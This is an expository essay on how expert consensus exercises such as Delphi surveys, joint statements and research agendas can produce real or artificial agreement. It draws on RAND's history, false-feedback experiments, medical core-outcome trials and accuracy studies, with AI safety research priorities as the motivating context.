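# Real and manufactured expert consensus in AI safety research priorities

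## What is a consensus exercise, and when is its agreement artificial?

A consensus exercise is any organised attempt to find or state what a group of experts agrees on. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, often run such exercises. They survey specialists about which risks are worst, gather signatures under public warnings, and publish lists of problems they want the field to take up. Some of these questions concern systems that nobody has built yet, so expert judgment has to stand in for data. A funder or official who hears that most experts agree has some reason to listen, but how much reason depends on how the experts came to agree.

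Suppose ten researchers all say that a safety test misses a certain kind of misbehaviour in AI models. Each of them may have run the test on a different model and watched it fail, or one may have run it while the other nine read her answer or each other's. All ten agree either way. Suppose also that a researcher's own investigation gives the right answer 70% of the time, and that a reader starts out thinking the test is equally likely to work or fail. One report of failure moves the reader's odds that the test fails to 7 to 3. Ten independent reports raise that ratio to the tenth power, or roughly 4,800 to 1. If nine of the ten only repeat the first, the odds stay at 7 to 3.

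Real experts fall somewhere in between. They read the same papers and often trained under the same few people, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which statisticians call correlated errors. An expert who has read a colleague's answer still adds a little evidence if she checks the argument and would have objected to a bad one. Consensus is manufactured when agreement comes mainly from how an exercise selects, asks, informs or counts its experts. This can happen without bad faith. Dayé's (2020) history of forecasting methods, *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, describes well-meaning people who adopted a flawed technique and kept it because they hoped it would do good.

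### Surveys in rounds, signatures and lists

A Delphi study is a survey in rounds, in which anonymous experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. A 2025 study used this method to survey 272 experts on AI risks. The result is a distribution of answers, such as how many experts think a risk is severe, moderate or slight. Readers can still find the minority view if the published report includes the whole distribution.

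A joint statement is a fixed text that experts sign or decline to sign. The list of names shows that each signatory found the text acceptable, but not how strongly they hold the view, or whether people missing from the list refused or were never asked to sign.

A research agenda lists or ranks the problems a field should work on. The list may be based on a wide survey or on the judgment of two authors. Agendas belong with the other two forms because readers also use them as a guide to what the field thinks matters.

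### Why RAND devised the Delphi study

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of a collaboration between the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company just after the Second World War. By Dayé's account, American officials needed forecasts about nuclear war and Soviet technology but had almost nothing to base them on, because past statistics were scarce and the atomic bomb had made much military experience look obsolete. Members of RAND's Mathematics Division proposed using experts' knowledge, including what they could not put into words, as data about the future. Dayé points out that this was circular, though hardly anyone at RAND seems to have noticed, because decision-makers had asked experts how to predict the future and the experts had recommended asking experts.

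The usual way to consult several experts was to have them meet. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967), written by one of the Delphi method's inventors, gives three objections to this. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, and studies had found no significant correlation between influence over a group and knowledge of the subject. Committees also spend time on irrelevant talk and press their members to compromise.

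Delphi's four features address those complaints. Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to a famous name and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Repeated rounds give them the chance to do so. Under controlled feedback, all communication passes through the facilitator, the team that writes the questions, summarises the answers and decides when to stop. A statistical summary, usually the median (the middle answer), represents the group, so nobody has to negotiate a common position.

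Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, shows the routine with a question about the world's population in the year 2000:

1. Each expert gives a number, and rates her own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
2. The facilitator sends back the median and the interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of the answers. Experts may revise, and they give their reasons. The low estimates in this case leaned on birth control and rising prosperity, the high ones on better medicine and farming.
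3. The experts see those reasons next to the new statistics, and write down which ones fail to convince them and why.
4. The experts see the objections too, and give a final number. The median of these final numbers is the group's answer.

A panel that goes through all of this has exchanged arguments. A facilitator can also run a simpler version and send back only the statistics, so the panelists learn how the group answered but not why.

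Delphi's founders were inconsistent, at least in their wording, about whether agreement was the goal. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe a method for getting the "most reliable opinion consensus" from a group. Four years later Dalkey wrote that the procedure made no particular attempt at unanimity and that a spread of opinion in the last round was the normal outcome. Later users have divided in the same way. *Ideometrics*, a 2025 paper on how to rank ideas, gives the four features much as above. *Strategic equity compensation*, a 2026 paper on paying staff in shares, keeps three of them but replaces the statistical summary with "expert consensus", which makes a possible finding part of the method.

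### Seven experts and a number of bombs

RAND ran the first Delphi study in 1951 and kept it secret for about ten years, so the published account dates from 1963. The study asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner, pick the best set of American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, the standard early handbook, defend the choice of method on the grounds that the alternative required a huge data-collection effort and a computer model almost too big for the machines of the day, and the model's results would still have depended mostly on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy.

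According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart, and the facilitators interviewed them after the first and the third. The opening estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1, and the closing ones ran from 167 to 360, a little over 2 to 1. Brown puts the final ratio at about 3 to 1, which is still much narrower than at the start. Dayé's book has separate figures for "final" and "corrected final" estimates, which may explain the mismatch.

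Brown reports that the experts' target lists stayed quite distinct, with only the steel industry common to all of them. The seven experts therefore roughly agreed on the number of bombs while disagreeing about the targets. These answers can be consistent, since different sets of targets might need similar numbers of bombs. But someone who saw only the final range would have thought the panel agreed on much more than it did.

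Delphi panels almost routinely produce convergence, a narrowing of the spread of answers from one round to the next. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most of RAND's experiments the range of answers shrank with every round. This happened both on almanac questions, where the facilitators could look up the truth, and on long-range forecasts, where they couldn't. In his 1967 paper, Dalkey named three causes that were clearly at work (social pressure, the passing of information between experts, and rethinking) but could not yet say how much each contributed. In one RAND test, a control group answered the same questions twice without feedback, and on most questions its answers converged about as much as those of people who had seen their group's results.

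Only some of this convergence is suspect. If an expert changes her answer because a colleague's argument showed her something she had missed, the group has learned something. Convergence is artificial when no new evidence or argument explains it. Readers can't tell the two apart from the final table, which shows people's final answers but not why they changed them. Whether the rounds improve the answers is also disputed. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that anonymous feedback usually made group estimates more accurate and that face-to-face discussion usually made them worse. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also written at RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

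### Five ways to manufacture agreement

- Organisers can choose experts who already think alike.
- They can word a claim so broadly that people with opposed views all accept it.
- Feedback can press experts towards the middle, whether or not they have learned anything.
- Dissenters can drop out between rounds and take their answers with them.
- A lenient consensus threshold, the rule that decides when answers are close enough to be reported as agreement, can turn a divided panel into a united one.

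The choice of experts is the hardest of these to avoid, because there is no neutral way to choose. Brown lists the usual criteria: standing among peers, years of experience, self-rated competence, and access to relevant information. Each gives a different panel, and standing among peers will favour whatever view the peers already hold. The invited experts also aren't a sample from which one could estimate what the whole field thinks. *US primary care in 2029*, a 2020 Delphi study on machine learning in medicine, states that representativeness is "neither intended nor assured". Linstone and Turoff are right that every committee and study group has the same problem, so it is not a special fault of Delphi. But a statement like "83% of experts agreed" is easier to mistake for a poll of the field than a committee's report is.

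Broad wording is most harmful in joint statements, which consist only of their text. Someone who wants to ban the largest AI models and someone who wants their makers to fill in a safety checklist can both sign a sentence saying that developers should take safety seriously. Questionnaires have a related problem. Linstone and Turoff's list of common reasons why Delphi studies fail begins with facilitators building their own view of the issue into the questions and leaving no room for another.

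Even mild pressure from feedback can change experts' answers. In the procedure that Dalkey described, only experts whose answers fell far from the median had to justify them. He meant this to bring out neglected arguments, and it can, but it also lets a busy expert avoid some writing by moving her number a little closer to the median. Experimenters have since tested how far panels will follow the group by showing them invented group results.

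Agreement in a consensus exercise can rise because dissenters leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 12 of 20 experts call a risk severe, and the facilitator has promised to report a consensus at 75% agreement. The first round falls short at 60%. Five of the eight dissenters, tired of explaining themselves to people who don't reply, skip the second round. Now 12 of 15 experts, or 80%, call the risk severe, and the facilitator reports a consensus. Linstone and Turoff warned in 1975 that when facilitators ignore disagreement, discouraged dissenters leave and the result is an "artificial consensus". With a 60% threshold, the facilitator would have reported a consensus after the first round, with all eight dissenters still on the panel.

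The stopping rule matters in the same way. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a 2023 survey of the literature, reports that rounds continue until the answers are stable, the panel reaches consensus, or a preset number of rounds is complete. If a facilitator keeps asking until the panel agrees, its final agreement is close to uninformative. Fixing the number of rounds beforehand avoids this problem and has no downside.

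### What the agreement is for

People want consensus for at least three purposes: to get a fact right, to choose what to work on, and to speak with authority. The same agreement can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

When the goal is to get a fact right, there is a good case for asking a group, partly as a matter of simple logic. Dalkey noted that the median is always at least as good an estimate as those of half the respondents. If the true number lies above the median, for example, everyone who answered below the median missed by more. This holds before any feedback, so it applies even to a one-shot survey, in which nobody sees the others' answers before giving their own. Dalkey also warned that a group has at least as much misinformation available to it as any one of its members, which he thought people usually overlooked. More rounds can spread misinformation as well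 as information. The experts' independence therefore matters a great deal for this purpose, and artificial convergence does real harm because it shrinks the visible uncertainty without reducing the error. In the case of the estimate of 167 to 360 bombs, nobody ever found out whether it was right.

Choosing what to work on is a different task because the answer depends on costs and values as well as facts. In an early attempt in 1966, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked a Delphi panel to divide an imaginary ten billion dollars among nearly a hundred proposed reforms of American education. The panel members knew the field and were used to making decisions, but according to Brown they still found the choices hard. There was no correct budget to check their answers against. The bomb study gave planners a single number, but its seven experts never agreed on which targets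 to choose and ended with seven different lists.

Authority depends on the audience as much as on the experts. The bomb study produced a narrow range, but heise online reports that the Air Force, which flew the long-range bombers, welcomed the study and the Navy rejected it. Copying among experts matters less for authority than for getting facts right. If nine researchers sign a warning because a tenth persuaded them, ten researchers still hold the view, and a minister may reasonably want to know that, but it would be a mistake to count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. Broad wording can also help a statement that only aims to get a risk onto the agenda, since more people can sign it. But it makes the statement nearly useless to a funder who can support only one of two proposals, one for better tests of AI models and one for better security around them, when the signatories would have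 split over which to fund.

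## Can a panel converge without learning anything?

Ten experts rate a risk from 1 to 9, and their answers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The median is 5.5, and four of the ten answers lie within one point of it. The facilitator sends the median back and everyone moves halfway towards it, so the 2 becomes 3.75 and the 9 becomes 7.25. After a second round of the same, all ten answers lie within one point of the median, which most consensus thresholds would count as agreement. But the average is still 5.5, so the group's estimate is as far from the truth as before.

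If the facilitator instead tells the panel both times that the median is 8, the experts converge just as tightly, around a different number.

| | At the start | After two true reports | After two false reports of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer | 2 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Highest answer | 9 | 6.4 | 8.25 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Answers within one point of the panel's own median | 4 | 10 | 10 |

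The final answers span 1.75 points in both cases, so someone who looks only at how closely the experts agree can't tell which panel saw its real median and which saw an invented number.

The honest version can mislead too. If the right answer is 8, one expert started with it and two started one point away, but nobody finished above 6.4. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, also fell to a quarter of its original value. A reader who treated the ten final answers as independent measurements would calculate a margin of error as small as 160 experts would have produced with the original spread.

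The statistician Morris DeGroot described the general case in 1974. In his model each person replaces her estimate with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates, including her own, and keeps the same weights every time. If x₁ to xₙ are the current estimates and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, then person i's next estimate is

wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. The ten experts with the true median fit this model, because their median and average happen to coincide. Each of them gives her own answer a weight of 0.55 and each of the other nine a weight of 0.05.

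DeGroot showed that if everybody gives everybody else at least some weight, repeated revision brings the whole group to a single number. The ten experts would have converged even if they knew nothing about the subject and had picked their initial ratings at random.

The number they settle on is a weighted average of the starting answers, and the weights depend on who listens to whom. Suppose the panel knows who gave the 9 and admires her, so that each revision moves everyone halfway to the midpoint between her current answer and the group's average. The panel then settles at 7.25. Delphi's anonymity prevents this, but it also means all ten experts respond to one number from one source. If that number is always 8, they will end up at 8 wherever they started.

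### Panels that followed an invented answer

Real experts might be more stubborn than this. An experimenter can test them with false feedback, which means showing a panel an invented group result. The invented result contains no information about the question, so a panel that moves towards it is converging without learning anything.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer tried this in a class of transport planners and described it in Linstone and Turoff's handbook. The 21 participants rated nine goals for a hypothetical two-mile transport link between a city centre and its new suburbs. They used a nine-point scale over four rounds, and between rounds they saw a chart of the group's ratings and their average. After the first round, the experimenters falsified the chart for the goal of keeping construction and running costs down. They chose that goal because the class seemed to agree about it and they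 expected the false figures to surprise most people. No written reasons came with the chart.

In the second round, some participants moved away from the group's true average and towards the false one. The experimenters then showed them the real second-round ratings. In the third round, the answers were close to those in the first but slightly lower, and they stayed that way. According to the experimenters, people saw that the group was closer to their original view than they had thought, and felt able to go back to it.

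DeGroot's model doesn't allow for this, because people in it have no memory of where they started. Ten experts who hear a false 8 once, and the true median from then on, settle at 6.75 and never return to 5.5. The planners evidently did remember, and some had probably changed what they wrote down without changing their minds. This fits with a questionnaire given afterwards, in which the participants who ended up closest to the most common answer tended to be less satisfied with the results and to say they had learned less from the feedback. Scheibe and his co-authors worried that anonymity had let people "capitulate, but only on paper", and that they might later hold to their original views. They also noted that the rounds went so fast that few people wrote down reasons, so the feedback was mostly charts.

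That experiment had one false chart, one class and no comparison group. A 1977 experiment on US Air Force officers studying for a business degree had a better design. Two groups of thirty officers answered the same thirty factual statements. One group saw falsified statistics on fifteen statements and the other on the remaining fifteen, so each group served as a comparison for the other. The experimenter largely succeeded in steering the answers to the values he wanted, and additional rounds helped. A similar study with other officers, on questions of value instead of fact, also succeeded. The officers who saw false statistics became less confident overall, so they followed the group while trusting their own answers less.

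The officers may have had little to go on, but the panelists in Tolon (2005), *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, knew more than enough mathematics to reach reasonable answers by themselves. They estimated the areas of irregular shapes, and most still tended to move towards the invented group answer. The effect again grew with repetition. Unlike the officers' confidence, theirs mostly rose over the rounds. This is more worrying, because a facilitator who asks experts how sure they are would take rising confidence as a good sign. Tolon concluded that knowing the subject isn't enough to make someone a good Delphi panelist.

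Repeating the false reports had the effect the arithmetic predicts. A single false report followed by honest ones had only a small lasting effect on the transport planners, whereas the officers and Tolon's panel drifted further the longer the false reports went on.

The participants in these experiments had every reason to believe that the figures came from their colleagues, and a competent colleague's answer is evidence, so the results don't show that they were foolish. The results don't show that facilitators cheat, either. They matter for honest exercises because a panel can't tell a false median from a sincere one that is badly off. If the organisers happened to invite people who overrate a risk, the first-round median will be too high, and the few who rated it correctly will feel the same pull as Tolon's mathematicians did.

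### A panel that mostly stayed put

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*. They recruited 252 people online and asked each ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Participants gave an answer, a reason and a confidence level. Then they saw between 6 and 18 other people's answers, each with a reason, and could revise their own.

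The researchers took the answers and reasons from thirty people they had questioned beforehand, but set the proportions so that two-thirds of the answers each participant saw contradicted her own. Participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and the changes made the forecasts worse about as often as better.

That last result is slightly better than it sounds. Most participants started out right on eight of the ten questions and split about evenly on the other two, so right initial answers outnumbered wrong ones. If changes for the better and for the worse were about equally common, people who started out wrong must have switched at a higher rate than people who started out right. The reasons they read may have helped some of them, though on one question changes for the worse clearly outnumbered the rest.

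These people may have held out when the officers and the mathematicians gave way because they had to answer yes or no. Someone who rates a goal 7 can move to 6, but someone who has said yes can only keep that answer or switch to no. Bolger and colleagues counted only switches, so a participant who went from 90% sure to 60% sure counted as unmoved.

Participants were about 77% confident on average before they saw the other answers. Suppose that each of the others has an independent 60% chance of being right, so that one answer shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. A participant who sees four answers against hers and two for it should drop from 77% to about 60% and keep her answer. If she sees twelve against and six for, she should drop to about 23% and switch. On this rough calculation, the yes-or-no format can explain why people in the small groups kept their answers, but far more people in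 the largest groups should have switched than did.

Participants had a good reason to discount the larger majorities, however. In half of the conditions, everyone who answered yes gave versions of one reason, and everyone who answered no gave versions of another. In the other half, each side had three reasons, which the researchers repeated to fill the larger groups. Even when participants were outvoted two to one, both sides had the same number of distinct reasons, so anyone judging by the arguments could sensibly ignore the majority. Bolger and colleagues prefer the explanation that people give their own opinions too much weight and interpret new information in favour of what they already think. Both explanations may be true. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, which fits the second.

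The size of the majority may also matter. In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) analysed five Delphi studies in which 628 mental health professionals completed all three rounds. The professionals answered yes or no on whether each of 160 to 184 aspects of a patient's functioning was relevant to treating schizophrenia. In the last round they saw their own earlier answer and the percentage of the panel that had called the item relevant, but no reasons. Only 11.2% of the answers changed, which looks similar to Bolger's result.

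But the two figures measure different things. Everyone in Bolger's experiment was in a minority, while most of the health professionals already agreed with their panel and had no reason to change their answers. On items that at least 75% of a panel had called relevant, about 12% of the average participant's answers were in the minority. Participants changed nearly half of those to the majority answer in the next round.

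Some of this movement would have happened without feedback, because people's answers vary a little when they answer the same question twice. On these same items, 5.5% of answers joined the majority and 3.7% left it, a net gain of only 1.8 percentage points. If one treats the switches that cancel out as noise, feedback moved roughly 15% of the minority answers to the majority, rather than nearly half. That is much closer to Bolger's one in ten, and it suggests that yes-or-no panels follow a majority reported without reasons only a little more readily than one reported with reasons.

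Agreement didn't always grow, either. When at least 75% of the panel had called an item relevant, support usually rose in the next round, and when fewer had, it usually fell. A two-to-one majority like Bolger's is below that mark. Barrios and colleagues take 75% as a natural consensus threshold, but they also mention another explanation. They had told participants to keep the final list as short as possible, and people trimming a list will drop the doubtful items first. All the participants saw feedback, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of trimming alone.

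The evidence on how written reasons affect opinions is mixed. Scheibe's participants, the officers and Tolon's mathematicians all changed their opinions after seeing false statistics without arguments. Barrios and colleagues cite earlier work by Rowe and Wright in which people changed their opinions less after reading arguments than after seeing statistics. But Bolger and colleagues cite a study in which giving reasons made people much more willing to take advice. A trial by Meijering and Tobi, described in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016), may reconcile these findings. Some experts saw only reasons, and others saw reasons and statistics. Both groups changed their opinions to about the same degree, but the experts who saw only reasons agreed less at the end. Arguments changed opinions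 in various directions, and the statistics seem to have brought those opinions closer together.

Panels followed false feedback most readily when they answered on scales or in numbers, saw statistics without arguments, and went through several rounds. Many ordinary Delphi studies have all three features. No experiment has varied the answer format, the reasons given and the size of the majority one at a time, so how much each contributes is a guess.

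### Real feedback in health research

Medical researchers have run randomised trials of feedback inside working Delphi studies, where the participants had a real stake in the result. These Delphi studies usually aim to produce a core outcome set, a short list of things that every clinical trial for a condition should measure. Patients and health professionals rate a long list of candidates from 1 to 9, and the items that enough of them rate as essential stay on the list.

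Brookes and colleagues ran three such trials, on surgery for bowel cancer, breast reconstruction and surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. In the last, participants used much the same method to choose information to give patients before an operation. Between rounds, all participants saw real ratings. Half saw only their own group's, so patients saw how patients had answered, and the other half saw the patients' and the professionals' ratings side by side.

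The type of feedback had almost no effect on how much people changed their ratings. Most groups changed their rating on about half of the items, whichever feedback they saw, and the average change was between 0.8 and 1.7 points. But the type of feedback did affect how often patients and professionals agreed. The table gives the share of items on which they reached the same decision, to keep or to drop, after the second round.

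| Trial | Saw own group only | Saw both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | 65% | 78% |

In all three trials, the spread of ratings shrank more among participants who saw both groups' ratings than among those who saw only their own group's. In the breast reconstruction trial, the spread grew slightly among those who saw only their own group's ratings. The oesophagus figures are less comparable than the others, because the participants who saw both groups' ratings also had a longer questionnaire.

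On one item in the bowel cancer trial, seeing professionals' ratings pulled patients towards them. Patients had given passing blood an average rating of 7, and professionals had given it a 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only other patients' ratings called it essential, against 55% of those who had also seen the professionals'. Another item went the opposite way. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, but the patients who learned this became less likely to call it essential. Brookes and colleagues couldn't explain that result. With this many items, some odd results will be due to chance, but this one is a reason not to assume that everyone moves towards the ratings they are shown.

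The patients did learn what surgeons and nurses think matters, which is useful if the aim is a list that both groups can live with. But they didn't learn why the professionals thought so, and there is no correct list to check the result against. Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone both groups' ratings partly because it may improve agreement, which makes sense if agreement is the goal. The 94% in the breast reconstruction trial should not be read as the amount of agreement that existed among patients and professionals, because the same kind of people agreed on 82% when they saw a different feedback page.

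A fourth trial found no such effect. In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues had 118 patients and 56 health professionals rate 79 outcomes of prostate cancer treatment. They compared the same two kinds of feedback and a third that pooled patients' and professionals' ratings. All three led to similar agreement and spread. But patients and professionals had agreed on 84% to 91% of the outcomes before they saw any feedback, so feedback could add little agreement. This fits Brookes's results, where feedback had less effect on individual ratings in the breast reconstruction trial, whose participants agreed most at the start.

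MacLennan and colleagues also invited participants to explain why they had changed a rating. Of the 110 who did, 51% said they had had time to reflect, and 33% mentioned other people's scores. Reflection is a better reason to change one's mind than conformity, and it would explain why RAND's control group converged without any feedback. But people don't always know what influenced them, and it is easier to write that they reconsidered than that they didn't want to stand out. The answers show that many participants rethought their ratings, but not how many would have settled on the same ratings without seeing the group's scores.

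In *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change*, Fish and colleagues collected people's reasons for moving a rating from one band of importance to another in three cancer surveys. They attribute much of the change to people thinking about the question from someone else's position. A surgeon who raises a rating because she has imagined living with a side effect has learned something, even if the only feedback she received was a number.

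### Why the same evidence can count twice

An expert who moves towards her peers may be right to do so. If ten equally competent people make independent errors, the average of their answers will typically be off by about a third as much as any one answer. Each would do best to adopt the average, which already includes her own answer. By that standard, the experts who moved halfway moved too little, and someone who won't move at all ignores the other nine answers. The argument is weaker if the experts share a source or training, because averaging cancels out random errors but not a shared bias, as Bolger and colleagues point out.

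Even with independent errors, the argument justifies only one revision. The first-round median summarises ten separate opinions, whereas the opinions behind the second-round median already incorporate the first-round median. After one halfway step, 45% of each expert's answer consists of the other nine people's original ratings, and after two steps the share is 67.5%. An expert who takes the narrower spread in later rounds as evidence that the answer is right is partly counting her own first answer as support.

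Panelists who moved too little toward the average in the first round can move closer in the second without harm, but treating their new agreement as new evidence is harmful. The effect is easiest to see with probabilities. Three researchers each check whether a safety test for AI models works, and each check is right 70% of the time. Beforehand, they think the test is equally likely to work or fail. Two checks indicate that it fails and one indicates that it works.

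1. Each researcher reports what her own check implies. The probabilities that the test fails are 70%, 70% and 30%.
2. They see each other's reports and combine them. The dissenting check cancels out one of the other two, which leaves odds of 7 to 3, so all three now report 70%. This is the right answer given what they know.
3. The facilitator announces that all three say 70%. A researcher who takes this for three new and independent findings multiplies the odds together and gets about 12.7 to 1, or 93%.
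4. If all three do this and then repeat the mistake, they reach odds of about 2,050 to 1.

Nobody has run another check since the first step. Three researchers with mixed evidence have become practically certain, and they agree perfectly.

Few experts would multiply odds this crudely, but people can make the same mistake intuitively. Tolon's panelists saw an invented figure round after round and mostly grew more confident. An expert can also make this mistake outside the panel if she reads the published consensus, forgets that her own answer went into it, and becomes surer of her view because so many colleagues share it. When she joins the next panel on the same question, her answer reflects the first panel's result, and a reader who combines the two panels counts her original evidence at least twice.

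Later rounds can still carry information, most clearly when they bring out an argument or a fact that some of the panel didn't have. A refusal to move can also be informative, because an expert who keeps her rating after seeing that nine others disagree may know something they don't. Bolger and colleagues argue that a panel's answers improve only if the people further from the truth move more than the people closer to it. Suppose that, among the same ten experts, the right answer is 8 and those who answered 2, 3 and 4 were guessing. If they realise this and move to 5.5 while everyone else stays put, the average rises from 5.5 to 6.25, which is closer to the right answer. The three have learned nothing new about the risk itself, only that others were better placed to judge it.

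The spread narrows in this case too, so the final ratings alone don't show which kind of convergence took place. The facilitator would need to know who moved and why. The change is an improvement if the three low raters moved because they had been guessing, but if the experts at 7, 8 and 9 moved because they disliked standing out, the panel has lost its three most accurate ratings.

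## Do repeated Delphi rounds make answers more accurate?

To test whether a panel has become more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. In 1968 RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know these figures but knew enough to make a sensible guess. Between rounds they saw the median and interquartile range of the group's estimates.

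Dalkey, who led the experiments, compared the medians before and after feedback on 220 questions. The median moved closer to the truth on 89 of them (about 40%), moved further away on 51 (23%) and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. No group got worse on more questions than it improved on, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A facilitator with similar questions should expect a second round to help and harm at about the same rates. The gains were small on average, partly because many first medians were already close to the truth. The closest ones tended to move further from it after feedback.

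### Why a group's estimate moves at all

Dalkey found that students changed their answers more when those answers were further from the median. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He compared this to two forces pulling on each answer, one toward the median and a much weaker one toward the truth.

The pull of the median makes a panel converge, but it can't improve the median by itself. If everyone moves towards the middle answer and nobody crosses it, the middle answer stays where it was. The average behaves similarly. Suppose person i starts at xᵢ and moves a share aᵢ of the way to the group's average, m. Her new answer is

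xᵢ + aᵢ(m − xᵢ),

and the group's average changes by the average of all the aᵢ(m − xᵢ). That equals minus the covariance of a and x, where covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. If everyone moves the same share of the way, the covariance is zero and the average doesn't change, which is why the ten experts in the earlier example kept an average of 5.5. It rises only if people with low answers move by larger shares than people with high ones, as it did when only the three low raters moved.

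RAND's groups improved partly because the students who changed their answers had been less accurate in the first round than those who kept them. But after feedback, the group as a whole also beat the students who had kept their answers on 125 questions, up from 94 before. Movement towards the average can't explain that increase, and Dalkey suspected that feedback had somehow brought out knowledge the students hadn't used the first time.

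He also concluded that the groups had converged too much. In the first round, a wider spread of answers came with a larger average error, so the spread gave some indication of how far to trust the median. After feedback, the same spread came with a larger error than before, so anyone who used the first-round relationship to judge the second-round median would trust it too much.

### New facts helped more than new statistics

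Dalkey hoped people would be less drawn to the median if the feedback gave them a less obvious target. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) told each student only where her own answer ranked in the group. On twenty general-knowledge questions, they found no improvement over giving the usual median and interquartile range. When they added a relevant fact to those statistics, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount and students changed more of their answers.

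Sharing written reasons had helped less in 1969. Students whose answers fell outside the middle half explained them, and the group read a summary before answering again. The group did no better than a control group that saw only statistics. Dalkey thought that adding more opinions might quickly stop helping, while adding hard information might not, and the 1970 result supports him. But RAND's experimenters could look up the answer when they chose which fact to add. A facilitator can't do that with an open question, and could mislead the whole panel by adding a fact that is true but unrepresentative.

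### Sackman's case against Delphi

Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies for his 1974 critique and judged them by the standards psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments. The studies lacked a systematic, repeatable way of choosing experts, and he cited considerable evidence that experts' answers often looked no different from laypeople's. Vague questions made the results ambiguous, and panelists gave snap judgments on complicated issues. He described the resulting agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

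His most serious objection was that most questions were not tied to any outcome that could later show whether the panel was right. He wanted companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked. Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack", and a journal devoted an entire issue to the replies.

The almanac experiments partly answer Sackman's criticism, because their questions have checkable answers. But students' success at estimating the number of telephones in Africa is weak evidence that Delphi helps engineers forecast a technology. Dalkey cited other experiments in which panels making predictions had behaved much like his students, but admitted that this needed better confirmation. Sackman's case also had gaps. He wrote that he had suggested, rather than proved, that most Delphi results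 were unreliable, and he didn't compare Delphi systematically with other ways of forecasting. For a planner whose realistic alternative is a meeting, whether Delphi does better than the meeting matters more than whether it meets the standards of a psychological test.

### How much of the improvement comes from thinking again?

A panelist in a later Delphi round has seen the group's answers and has also had another chance to think. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, separated these two influences. Participants forecast economic and political events, then revised their forecasts with no feedback or with one of two kinds of feedback. Accuracy rose in all three conditions, including the one without feedback.

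A before-and-after comparison can therefore credit feedback with improvement that comes from answering a second time. If a panel's average error falls from 20 points to 15, while people who answer twice without feedback go from 20 to 17, feedback accounts for two of the five points. In most working Delphi studies, no group answers twice without feedback, so researchers can't make this subtraction. Rowe and Wright think similar improvements came about by different processes, and they don't conclude that feedback does nothing. They think their results broadly support the theory of errors, in which the less accurate panelists change their answers and the more accurate ones keep theirs.

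RAND's own tests had suggested the opposite. In two experiments, students answered twenty questions and then answered them again without feedback, after a day in one experiment and half an hour in the other. Across both, the median answer improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16. Dalkey concluded that rethinking alone was useless or harmful and that feedback was what improved the answers, but his figures don't support so strong a conclusion. In the experiment with a comparison group, the students with feedback improved on eight questions and got worse on five, while those without it improved on nine and got worse on nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

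The type of question may explain some of the conflict. Rethinking may help someone who is forecasting an election and remembers a poll she had overlooked, but it can't help someone who knows nothing about the subject, such as telephones in Africa. Even with forecasts, though, rethinking doesn't reliably help. Researchers at the University of Reading studied people who predicted the scores of English Premier League football matches and could revise their predictions before kick-off. The revisions tended to make the predictions significantly worse, mostly because people changed the number of goals by too much. Since neither rethinking nor feedback reliably improves accuracy on its own, a facilitator can't assume that a panel's third-round answer is better than its first.

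### Delphi compared with averaging and with meetings

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews older experiments that compared Delphi's accuracy with that of other methods.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi more accurate | Delphi less accurate | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple average of separate answers | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

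Delphi was more accurate than averaging in 12 of the 14 comparisons that had a winner. If it were no better than averaging, it would do at least that well less than 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats ordinary discussion is weaker, because its record of five wins and one loss would happen by luck about 11% of the time. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

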